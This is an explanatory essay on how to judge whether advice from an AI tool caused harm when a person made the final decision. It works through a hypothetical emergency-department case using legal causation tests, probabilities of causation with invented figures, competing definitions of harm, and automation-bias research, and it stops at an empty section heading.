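# Attributing harm to advisory AI when a human makes the final decision

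## The steps between an AI's advice and a harm

Advisory AI is software whose output informs a person's decision but can be rejected by that person. Examples include a hospital tool that scores a patient's risk, the scores that judges see before a bail hearing or loan officers see before approving credit, and a chatbot that a member of the public asks about a rash. When such a decision ends badly, a court, a regulator, a hospital's safety team and the developer will each have different reasons for asking whether the output contributed. They all need to know what the person did because of the output and what would have happened without it.

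People who catalogue AI failures already sort them by how involved a human was. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, uses four levels from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. At the first level, the system acts without human review. At the second, a person monitors it. At the third, a person approves its drafts, alerts or scores case by case, and at the fourth, a person acts using the system as a tool. Advisory AI mostly falls toward the human end of this scale. However, the scheme never counts the person harmed as the human in the loop, so it classes the case of a chatbot user who follows bad advice and falls ill as "out-of-the-loop". For questions of cause, it makes more sense to treat that user like a doctor or judge advised by AI, since the user also read the advice and could have ignored it.

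### One case and four links

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. The department has a tool that reads the patient's record and vital signs and displays a risk label for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The tool labels her "low risk". The doctor sends her home without a scan. Two days later she dies, and the post-mortem finds a clot in her lung.

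It is tempting to stop there and blame the label. To get from the label to the death, though, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The output was wrong or misleading.
2. The doctor saw it, and it changed the decision.
3. The changed decision changed the outcome.
4. The outcome was a harm.

Health informatics has a similar idea, the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* describes a chain in which a clinician must use a record system, retrieve information, make a decision and start a process, such as ordering a test, before the patient's outcome can change. Each stage depends on the previous one but doesn't guarantee that the next will follow.

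The first step is the AI's output. Even a good tool will label some patients "low risk" who turn out to have a clot. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of a disease to a patient who does not have it. That one case can't show whether the device malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of having the disease leaves a 20% chance of not having it. A group of patients can reveal a fault. If 30 people in 100 have the disease and the device gives each of the 100 an 80% chance, its probabilities are too high. An output can also be accurate but misleading. The paper's hypothetical example is a tool that reports diabetes risk as log odds, a scale that most people have trouble converting to a probability.

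Even a wrong output may not be the software's error. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow heart analysis and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the first result was a false negative, and the patient needed urgent catheterisation. According to Babic and colleagues, the manufacturer investigated and attributed the mistake to an analyst.

The next step is the doctor's decision, which the label may not have affected. The doctor may never have looked at that corner of the screen, or may have already examined the woman, settled on a strained muscle and begun the discharge letter when the label appeared. In the second case, the pre-advice judgement (what the doctor thought or intended before seeing the output) was already to send her home. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected utility of acting on it minus the expected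 utility of carrying on as before. The telehealth review *The medium, the message and the measure* points out that this value is zero whenever the information leads to no change. The same reasoning applies to bad information, so a wrong label that changes nothing the doctor does cannot hurt the patient. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information points the other way, makes it more plausible that the label influenced the doctor. But it is a tendency across many people and does not show whether this doctor was influenced.

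Even if the label changed the doctor's decision, she might have died whatever the doctor did. The scan might have missed the clot, or the clot might have been untreatable or formed the day after she went home. Timing alone therefore proves little about the cause of her death. Babic and colleagues examined 943 incident reports on AI medical devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's database, two of which were coded as deaths. Both patients had died while using a blood glucose monitor, but neither report gave any reason to think that the device had contributed.

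The last link is that the outcome was a harm. This is usually obvious when the outcome is a death, but philosophers define harm in more than one way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) separates two families of definition. On a causal account, a decision harms someone if it causes the bad outcome, while on a counterfactual account it harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. If the woman also had a torn aorta that would have killed her the same evening, the decision that caused her death harmed her on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. The question comes up more often outside medicine. For example, a loan officer who follows a score and refuses credit has not obviously harmed an applicant who would have defaulted and lost the house.

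### The but-for test

The but-for test asks whether a harm would have happened without the alleged cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Courts then consider "proximate cause", which is whether the connection between the cause and the harm is close enough, or of the right kind, to count.

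For the woman in the emergency department, the but-for test takes two steps. First, would the doctor have ordered a scan without the label? Second, would the woman have lived if she had been scanned? If both answers are yes, the label is a but-for cause of her death.

The test works well in everyday cases, but it is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two hunters who independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. The man would still have died if either hunter had not fired, so under the test, neither hunter caused his death. Something similar could easily happen with advice. Suppose a senior colleague also told the doctor that a clot was unlikely, and either the label or the colleague's opinion would have been enough for the doctor to send the woman home. Under the test, neither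 would then count as a cause.

Legal theorists address this with the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The label, the doctor's trust in it and the untreated clot form such a set without the colleague's opinion, so the label counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the colleague's opinion. But the test may count too many things as causes. Gardner describes a man who is already driven by hatred to kill, and a bystander who reminds him how much he hates his victim. Under NESS, the reminder is a cause. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who helped to develop the test, were reluctant to call such encouragement straightforwardly causal. A label that merely confirms what the doctor has already concluded is much like that reminder, and theorists have not agreed on how to treat it.

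A further complication is that the patient died because a scan did not take place, not because of anything someone did to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Courts often treat preventing a rescue as causing the drowning, though they sometimes treat it as a mere failure to help, which usually brings no liability. If the label stopped a scan that the doctor was about to order, the lifeguard comparison seems to fit better. If the doctor had no scan in mind, the tool only failed to prompt one.

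### Can it cause harm, and did it here?

General causation means that a thing can cause a kind of harm, and individual causation means that it caused this harm to this person. For the emergency tool, the general question is whether "low risk" labels ever lead doctors to skip scans that would have saved lives. A trial could answer that by comparing departments with and without the tool. But the woman's family could not learn from the trial whether she was one of the extra deaths or would have died without the tool too.

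A detailed file on her case is also not entirely sufficient without general evidence about how doctors behave. If trials had shown that doctors pay no attention to these labels, an investigator would need unusually strong evidence that this doctor did. The law, as Gardner notes, deals mostly with single causal relations, while scientific evidence is mostly about regularities. Much of the difficulty in attributing harm to AI advice comes from having to move from one to the other.

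### "No advice" or "correct advice"

To answer "Would she have lived without the label?", an investigator has to choose what the doctor would have seen instead, such as a blank screen or the right label. The choice of comparison case can reverse the answer. The table assumes that a scan would have saved her and that the doctor would have acted on a "high risk" label.

| Without the tool, the doctor would have | A correct output would have been | Did the label make a difference, against no advice? | Against correct advice? |
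|---|---|---|---|
| ordered a scan | "high risk" | yes | yes |
| sent her home | "high risk" | no | yes |
| ordered a scan | "low risk" | yes | no |

In the bottom row, the tool's output of "low risk" was the best conclusion available from her data. It was correct for patients like her, but she happened to have a clot.

Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the law implicitly chooses what to compare a defendant's conduct with. Where a claimant must show that a breach of duty caused the damage, the court has to replace the breach with lawful conduct and ask whether the claimant would then have fared better. For a defective tool, this suggests comparing its advice with correct advice. A hospital deciding whether to keep the tool has more reason to compare it with no tool.

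At present, a speeding driver is liable only if the accident would not have happened at the speed limit. That can be hard to prove, which weakens the deterrent, so *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability under the Negligence Rule* (Shavell, 2024) proposes asking instead whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. This is usually easier to show, because the car would not have been on the road. With advice, however, the proposed test can be harder to meet than the current one, because a doctor without the tool would still have to decide and might make the same mistake.

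Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the no-advice comparison. They study systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They call a bad outcome "avoidable" if it would not have occurred under a human deciding alone, and "inevitable" otherwise. By that standard the death in the middle row is inevitable, although a correct label would have prevented it. If the model never flagged an inevitable case for review, they still assign responsibility to the model and to whoever designed the flagging. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, because flagging would not have changed the result, but they are judging what a responsible system ought to do as well as what caused the outcome.

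### Correct outputs and ignored warnings

A correct output can contribute to harm through bad luck, but also by discouraging the decision-maker from checking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker for whom gathering information takes effort and who gathers only as much as seems worthwhile. Accurate advice makes further checking seem less worthwhile. If the advice is strong enough to discourage checking but not precise enough to replace it, the final decision gets worse, even though the decision-maker is behaving sensibly given the effort saved. For example, a doctor who reads a reasonable "low risk" might not ask about a patient's swollen calf. The paper derives a condition (a form of convexity) under which advice never lowers the quality of decisions, and proves that wherever the condition fails, some two-valued signal will lower it. A label of "low risk" or "high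 risk" is a two-valued signal. The result is theoretical and does not show how often real doctors behave this way.

Suppose instead that the tool shows "high risk", the doctor dismisses it, and the woman dies. The same questions now apply to the refusal, including whether the doctor saw the warning and whether a scan would have led to treatment in time. The comparison case is now a doctor who followed the advice. The tool may still have contributed to the death, since a month of false alarms gives a doctor some reason to dismiss the next alarm.

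### Cause, blame and liability

None of this shows that anyone did wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible". Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Moral responsibility requires causation, some control over one's actions, and the ability to foresee their consequences. Legal liability has its own conditions. Negligence, for example, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that resulted from the breach and was of the kind the duty exists to prevent.

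So the doctor may have caused the death without deserving blame, if trusting the label was reasonable and nothing else suggested a clot. The tool may also have caused it, but Porter and colleagues hold that software cannot be morally or legally responsible, so the inquiry has to move on to the people and institutions behind it. Porter and colleagues also treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for liability. Employment is a partial exception because, as Gardner explains, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without having contributed to the harm. A hospital may therefore have to pay for a death to which only its doctor contributed.

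Confusing causation with blame or liability does practical damage. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. People also make the reverse mistake and infer what caused a harm from who paid for it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that in England and Wales the clinician, backed by their employer, is the most attractive defendant, because a claim against a party further up the supply chain needs expensive proof of a defect and of causation. If they are right, a settlement by the hospital is weak evidence about what the tool did.

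### Why the human decision makes it harder

An AI's advice has an effect only through a person who can refuse it, whereas a drug acts on the body whatever the patient thinks of it. Doctors might also give the same advice very different weight, from letting it decide the matter to ignoring it. But refusing the advice does not prove that it had no effect. Lawton and colleagues point out that a clinician who overrides the tool's recommendation has probably still been influenced by it, and may have begun to doubt their own assessment as a result.

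The European Commission took the opposite view in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which excluded damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so proving causation is no harder than it would be without AI. It officially withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission's reasoning is right about the link between the doctor's decision and the death, but it doesn't address whether the AI's label influenced the doctor, which must also be examined to determine whether the tool contributed.

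An earlier act can still count as a cause of harm when a human makes the final decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later actor breaks the causal chain in Anglo-American law only if several conditions are all met. Two of them are that the actor is highly culpable, usually acting intentionally and at least recklessly, and that the actor acts independently of any motive the earlier party supplied. A doctor who relied on the label in good faith would seem to meet neither condition.

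The evidence for those middle steps is usually thin, because people seldom record why they followed a piece of advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, requires explicit evidence of the connection before a coder marks that a user took an action because of the AI and came to regret it. For example, the user might write that they sent the email the AI drafted and that it backfired. If the user acted before the conversation, there is no causal link. If the connection is unclear, the coder marks "unknown" or "no". Under that rule, a coder would mark the woman's case "unknown" if the discharge note read "embolism unlikely, sent home" and didn't mention the label.

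## Calculating the probability that the advice made the difference

Even if nobody wrote down why the doctor sent the woman home, an investigator may know how often doctors scan such patients with and without a label, and how often the patients die with and without a scan. The investigator can use those rates to calculate the chance that the label made the difference, or at least a range for it.

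The number is the probability of necessity: the probability that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, define it using an outcome that nobody can observe. Let X = 1 if the tool showed "low risk" and X = 0 if it showed nothing. Let Y = 1 if the patient died and Y = 0 if she lived. Let Y₀ be what would have happened to the same patient if X had been 0. Then:

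PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

The probability that the advice made the difference is the share of patients who would have lived without the label, among those who got the label and died. A trial instead measures the rise in deaths among everyone who got the label. Most of those people survived, so the trial's result doesn't directly answer the woman's family, who are asking about the patients who died.

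Since Y₀ is invisible for anyone who did get the label, death rates alone don't usually fix the probability of necessity. They do limit it. Suppose that the label is as good as randomly assigned, so that patients with and without it are otherwise alike. Write p₁ for the risk of death with the label and p₀ for the risk without it. Tian and Pearl prove that

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

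and that nobody can narrow this range without assuming more.

Suppose 120 of every 1,000 patients die with the label and 78 of every 1,000 die without it (invented figures, like all those for this case). At most 78 of the 120 would have died anyway, so at least 42 of them, or 35%, would have lived without the label. The upper limit is 100%, because the same counts would appear if the label caused all 120 deaths and prevented 78 others.

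Monotonicity, the assumption that a suspected cause never prevents the harm in anyone, rules that possibility out. Everyone who would die without the label would then also die with it, so exactly 42 of the 120 owe their deaths to it. The two limits collapse into a single value:

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀ / p₁

This is the excess fraction. Epidemiologists often call it the "attributable fraction", which Tian and Pearl consider a misnomer because it only compares two rates. It measures attribution only if the cause is as good as randomly assigned and monotonicity holds. They add that people who use it rarely state either assumption.

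### The emergency department case in numbers

Suppose doctors scan 60% of patients like the woman when the tool shows no label, 25% when it shows "low risk", and 95% when it correctly shows "high risk". The death rate is 3% among patients they scan and 15% among those they don't.

The first step is to calculate the chance that the label changed the decision. Of 100 such patients labeled "low risk", 75 go without a scan. Without the label, 40 would have gone without one. If the label never prompts a scan, those 40 are all among the 75, and the label made the difference for the other 35. The chance that it changed the decision for any one unscanned patient is therefore (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47%.

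The second step, from the decision to the death, uses the same formula with the missing scan as the suspected cause. The chance that a scan would have saved an unscanned patient who died is 1 − 0.03 / 0.15, or 80%. The other 20% of these patients would have died even with a scan, for instance because treatment came too late.

Multiplying the two gives a 37% chance that the label made the difference, so on these figures it probably did not.

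That answer compares the label with no advice. If we compare it with correct advice instead, the first step becomes (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 93%, and the product is 75%. The probability has doubled, though only the comparison case has changed.

Now suppose the chart shows that the doctor ordered a scan and cancelled it just after the label appeared. The order records what the doctor intended before the advice, so the investigator no longer has to estimate it from other doctors' habits. The first step becomes close to certain and the product is about 80%. The investigator would still have to check whether something else that could explain the cancellation, such as a normal blood test result, arrived in those minutes.

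| Comparison or evidence | Chance that the label changed the decision | Chance that a scan would have saved her | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against no advice | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| Against correct advice | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| Chart shows a scan ordered, then cancelled | about 100% | 80% | 80% |

Tian and Pearl's formulas cover only causes and outcomes with two values, but real tools often have more than two settings, such as "low", "medium" and "high". Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, give the narrowest possible limits for any number of values, so an investigator could also compare "low" with "medium".

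Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a patient who survived without the suspected cause would have died with it. For this label it is (0.12 − 0.078) / 0.922, or under 5%. A developer can therefore be right that the label would have made no difference to the great majority of patients, even if a family is also right that there is a 37% chance it killed this one.

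### What the 37% depends on

The calculation needs five assumptions:

1. The label is as good as randomly assigned. If the 60% comes from a department without the tool, its doctors and patients have to be like hers.
2. Whether a patient gets a scan is also as good as random. This is the hardest to believe, because doctors scan the people who look ill.
3. Monotonicity holds at both steps. No doctor scans because of a "low risk" label, and no scan kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.
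4. The label affects survival only through the scan. If it also led the doctor to skip the usual warning to come back if the pain returned, the calculation leaves out some of its effect.
5. The two steps are independent. Among the unscanned patients who died, those who lost a scan because of the label were no more and no less likely to be saveable than the rest.

Independence could easily fail. Suppose doctors who see no label tend to scan the sickest patients. The 35 patients in 100 who lose a scan because of the label are then sicker than the 40 whom doctors would have sent home anyway. If the 35 die at a rate of 20% without a scan and the 40 at about 11%, the average is still 15%. But if a scan would cut everyone's risk of death to 3%, the probability that the label made the difference is 53%.

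Monotonicity could fail too. A doctor who distrusts the tool might order a scan out of caution on seeing "low risk", and a scan can injure a patient, for example through a reaction to the contrast dye. Ignoring whether a patient was scanned, the overall risk of death is 12% with the label (25% × 3% + 75% × 15%) and 7.8% without it (60% × 3% + 40% × 15%). These are the 120 and 78 deaths per 1,000 from before, and they give an excess fraction of 35%, slightly below 37% because a few of the 120 patients had a scan and died anyway. Without monotonicity, 35% is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity. A label that caused 70 deaths per 1,000 and prevented 28 would produce the same death rates, but the probability of necessity would be 70 / 120, or 58%.

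Knowing the steps between the label and the death narrows the range. If the investigator drops monotonicity but keeps the other assumptions, the chance that the label changed the decision lies between 47% and 80%. The upper limit is 80% because doctors without a label would have scanned at most 60 of the 75 unscanned patients. The chance that a scan would have saved her lies between 80% and 100%. Multiplying the two gives a 37% to 80% chance that the label made the difference, compared with 35% to 100% from death rates alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this method to cases where the investigator only partly knows how the causes connect, which can still exclude some of the hypothetical populations that would fit the data.

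Data on patients who resemble the one who died can also narrow the limits. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from characteristics that researchers measured in the original studies. If the woman had a swollen calf, the rates for patients with swollen calves are more informative than the rates for everyone with chest pain. Suppose doctors scan 90% of those patients when there is no label and 40% when the label is "low risk". The chance that the label changed the decision is then 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, and if a scan is as effective for them as for everyone else, the product is 67%.

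Random assignment is the assumption most likely to cause errors when people choose whether to consult the AI, as users of a chatbot do. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the excess fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, where half the population chooses the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Combining the two data sets shows that the drug certainly killed him.

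The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 people would die. Non-users are half the population and die at a rate of 28 in 1,000, so they account for all 14 deaths. This means that none of the people who choose the drug would have died without it, so the drug caused every death among users. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the lesson also applies to AI advice. A trial that assigns people to use a chatbot may be a poor guide to how it affects those who seek one out, and records of voluntary use can correct for this.

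Analysts can also assume that assignment is nearly random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) caps how far hidden factors can shift a person's chance of being exposed to the cause. In a simulation based on a trial of a job-search programme, a small cap narrowed the range for the probability of necessity by about 40%. If hidden factors shift the chance of exposure by more than the cap, the range may not contain the correct value.

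### When the but-for test misses a cause

The probability of necessity expresses the but-for test as a number, so it misses the same cases. Of the 75 unscanned patients in the example, 40 would have gone without a scan anyway, and the calculation treats the label as irrelevant to all of them. But the doctor may well have acted on the label for some of those 40, even if something else would have led to the same decision without it.

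This can happen in two ways. In overdetermination, as with the two hunters who each fire a fatal shot, the label and the senior colleague both persuade the doctor at the same moment. In pre-emption, one cause takes effect before the other can. Suppose the doctor reads the label at 2 pm and decides against the scan. The colleague comes by at 2.10 and would have argued against a scan, but the doctor has already decided and doesn't ask. Without the label, the colleague would have talked the doctor out of the scan, so the label fails the but-for test even though the doctor plainly acted on it.

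The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation (what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause such events) to deal with cases like these. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a later version of it, adapted to say that one event *rather than another* caused one outcome rather than another. It has three conditions:

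- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other facts such that, if those facts stay as they actually were, replacing the cause with the alternative changes the outcome.
- The cause includes nothing superfluous.

If the set of other facts is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Holding other facts fixed lets the condition identify causes that the but-for test misses.

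To apply this to the pre-emption case, an investigator writes down what depends on what. Let L mean that the label appears and C that the colleague comes by. Let A mean that the doctor drops the scan because of the label, B that the doctor drops it because of the colleague, and N that there is no scan. The equations are:

- A = L
- B = C and not A
- N = A or B

L and C were both true, so A was true, B was false and the woman had no scan. If we remove the label and let the other variables change accordingly, A becomes false, B becomes true, and she still has no scan. But the colleague did not in fact talk the doctor out of anything, so we can hold B false when we remove the label. The scan then goes ahead, so the label is an actual cause of the missing scan. Beckers and colleagues use equations of the same form for a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball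 hits his body.

The result is different in cases of overdetermination. If the label and the colleague both persuaded the doctor at once not to order a scan, the doctor still wouldn't order one if we removed the label and left the colleague's opinion unchanged, but would if we removed both. The label and the opinion are then the cause together, and the label is "part of a cause". That seems fair, and it avoids the but-for test's odd conclusion that nothing persuaded the doctor.

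In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would also have rejected her if she had been a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if she had had good credit, because it would not have checked. By the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed, she would have got the loan had she been a man. This makes her gender the cause, which is surely right.

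For the emergency department, 37% is therefore a minimum for the chance that the label was an actual cause. Every but-for cause is an actual cause, but the label may also have been an actual cause for some of the 40 patients whom the calculation set aside. Finding out how many would take evidence about what the doctors were attending to when they decided, which death rates don't provide. Tian and Pearl warn that the probability of necessity is too crude for chains with several stages, and that a better definition has to include the process in between.

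One problem with the account is that the answer depends on which equations the investigator writes. The label is a cause if the doctor was wavering and the label settled the matter, but not if the doctor had already decided to send the woman home, because the right equations then give the label no influence. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the model, but argue that writing it down at least makes the disagreement explicit.

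A more serious objection is that holding facts fixed can make almost anything a cause. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have worked. The officer's inaction therefore counts as an actual cause of the death, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. An investigator who wants to blame a tool for failing to warn could do so in the same way, by holding fixed the absence of an obstacle that a warning would have triggered.

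The number of sets of facts to check also grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a practical limit for large models, but it hardly matters for a case with five or six variables, like the woman's. For large models, Urbaniak and colleagues propose averaging over many such sets instead of searching for one that works. Their method scores each candidate cause and can give less weight to far-fetched combinations. But the analyst has to choose the weights and needs a full model of how the causes work.

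### Harm compared with what?

Even if the label caused her death, whether it *harmed* her depends on a baseline, and two groups of researchers have disagreed about what kind to use.

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual view of harm and ask the user to name a default action, which plays the same role as the comparison case. The harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting only the possibilities in which the default does better. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no label, the harm to a patient who got the label and died is the probability of necessity. For the woman, the harm is 0.37, or 0.75 if the default is a correct label.

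Richens and colleagues motivate their definition of harm with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1 because the treatment itself kills nobody. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

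In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate harm of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it is an actual cause of them ending up below that level and an alternative would have left them better off. They also consider all the alternatives at once. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those if its effects are independent of treatment 1's, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and it causes all of those deaths, including the deaths of people the disease would have killed.

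The same split applies to advice. Imagine a tool that never dissuades a doctor from ordering a scan but sometimes gives no warning when a rival product would have given one. The tool is harmless under Richens and colleagues' method if the default is having no tool. Under Beckers and colleagues' method, it harms every patient the rival's warning would have saved, as long as the rival was a real option and the default is survival.

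Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a comparison of harms would favor doing nothing over treatment 2. They also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's action is compared with itself and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison. An action can't be harmful compared with itself, so anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. As for the two treatments, they say that in medicine a drug that saves fewer people than its rival is normally described as less beneficial, not harmful.

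Pre-emption is a problem for the counterfactual view here too, because if the colleague would have talked the doctor out of the scan anyway, the woman would have been no better off without the label. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths, for instance ignoring the label's effect on what the colleague did. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose the paths, which gives the person building the model a lot of freedom. The objection is fair, but their own default level of wellbeing leaves a similar amount of freedom. They acknowledge this with the example of a waiter who gets no tip. He is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in countries where he can't.

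Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI system that reads brain scans. The system is more accurate than humans overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about which default to use. Their definition can express both positions, but it doesn't determine which one is right. An investigator therefore has to state the default along with the number, and should probably report the number for more than one default.

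Researchers also disagree about whether harm in this sense should affect decisions about medical treatment in general. Suppose one tool prevents 30 deaths and causes 10, while another prevents 20 and causes none. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of going by the net effect, which rates the two tools equally. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would also consider the deaths caused, and so prefer the second tool. Dawid and Senn answer that the data are rarely enough to determine how many deaths a treatment caused and how many it prevented. The calculation of the 37% relies on monotonicity for the same reason.

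### If the doctor could have gone either way

So far, the calculations have assumed that there is a fact about what the doctor would have done without the label, even if nobody knows it. On that assumption, some doctors would have scanned this patient and others wouldn't, and the 60% reflects the mix. But perhaps the same doctor, with the same patient and in the same state of mind, could have either ordered the scan or not. Watson and Beckers work out what happens to the probability of necessity when some of the randomness would remain even if the investigator knew every hidden factor.

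The widest limits, which require no assumptions about how the cause works, stay the same. The single value of 37% no longer holds, because it depends on monotonicity, which becomes a very strong assumption. It would require that for every combination of doctor and patient, the doctor was either certain to skip the scan after seeing the label or certain to order one without it. That rules out any doctor who might have either ordered or skipped the scan, both with the label and without it.

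At the opposite extreme, there are no hidden factors, and all remaining variation is due to chance. The doctor's decision to skip the scan after seeing the label is then no evidence of what the same doctor would have done without it. The chance of a scan without the label is the usual 60%, and the chance of surviving after a scan is the usual 97%. Multiplying these gives a 58% chance that, without the label, the patient would have been scanned and survived.

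The patient's condition is unlikely to have been pure chance, since she either had a treatable clot that day or she didn't. If only the doctor's decision is random, the probability is 60% for the first step and stays at 80% for the second, so the product is 48%.

Watson and Beckers also offer a weaker assumption, "stochastic monotonicity". Under this assumption, at the first step, the label never makes any doctor less likely to skip the scan, but the same doctor could decide either way, with or without the label. The excess fraction then becomes a lower bound, and the probability that the label changed the decision lies between 47% and 67%. If stochastic monotonicity also replaces monotonicity at the second step, the product lies between 37% and 67%.

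This approach gives even a label with no effect a positive probability of having caused harm. Suppose that doctors scanned 60% of patients whether or not they saw the label. If all the remaining variation in their decisions is chance, there is still a 60% probability that an unscanned patient would have had a scan without the label, because removing the label means drawing the chance outcome again. Watson and Beckers recognise this and suggest using the probability of harm for a treatment with no effect as a reference point. Before attributing harm to the label, an investigator would at least need to show that it changes how often doctors scan.

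We could partly test how random doctors' decisions are by showing the same doctor the same case twice, some months apart, and seeing how often they change their minds for no visible reason. If they almost never do, 37% is the better figure, and if they often do, the probability moves towards 48%. This matters much less when the chart shows that the doctor ordered a scan and then cancelled it because of the label. The chart then records what the doctor chose without the label, and the probability is about 80% whether or not that choice was partly luck.

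## How far wrong advice changes what people decide

Researchers can directly test the link between an output and a decision by giving people deliberately wrong advice and recording what they decide. Most of this work concerns automation bias, an idea that began in aviation research. The bias leads to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong output. A doctor who skips a scan because of a false "low risk" label has made a commission error.

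### How the experiments work

In one common design, participants answer a question, see the advice and answer again. If someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one after reading wrong advice, the advice is very probably the reason, although a few people change their minds on a second look anyway. But people may defend an answer they have already given, so a label that appears before the doctor has formed a view could have more influence than this design suggests.

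Other researchers randomly assign people to wrong advice, correct advice or no advice and compare the groups. Participants don't have to give an answer before seeing the advice, but the result is an average, so researchers can't tell which people the advice swayed. The result also depends on whether wrong advice is compared with correct advice or with none.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

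weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks the woman with chest pain has a 30% chance of a clot, the tool displays 5%, and the doctor settles on 20%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 25 points towards the tool's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight ranges from 0, if the doctor ignores the tool, to 1, if the doctor adopts its figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, while general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI's help moved 54% of the way. Moving about halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate.

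The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. Many researchers also cut off values below 0 or above 1, which can hide how far some people moved. For attributing harm, a bigger limitation is that a change in an estimate may not change the decision. If the doctor scans anyone with at least a 10% chance of a clot, moving from 30% to 20% still leads to a scan. A doctor who started at 12% and gave the tool the same weight would end up at about 9% and send the woman home.

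### Doctors who received wrong advice

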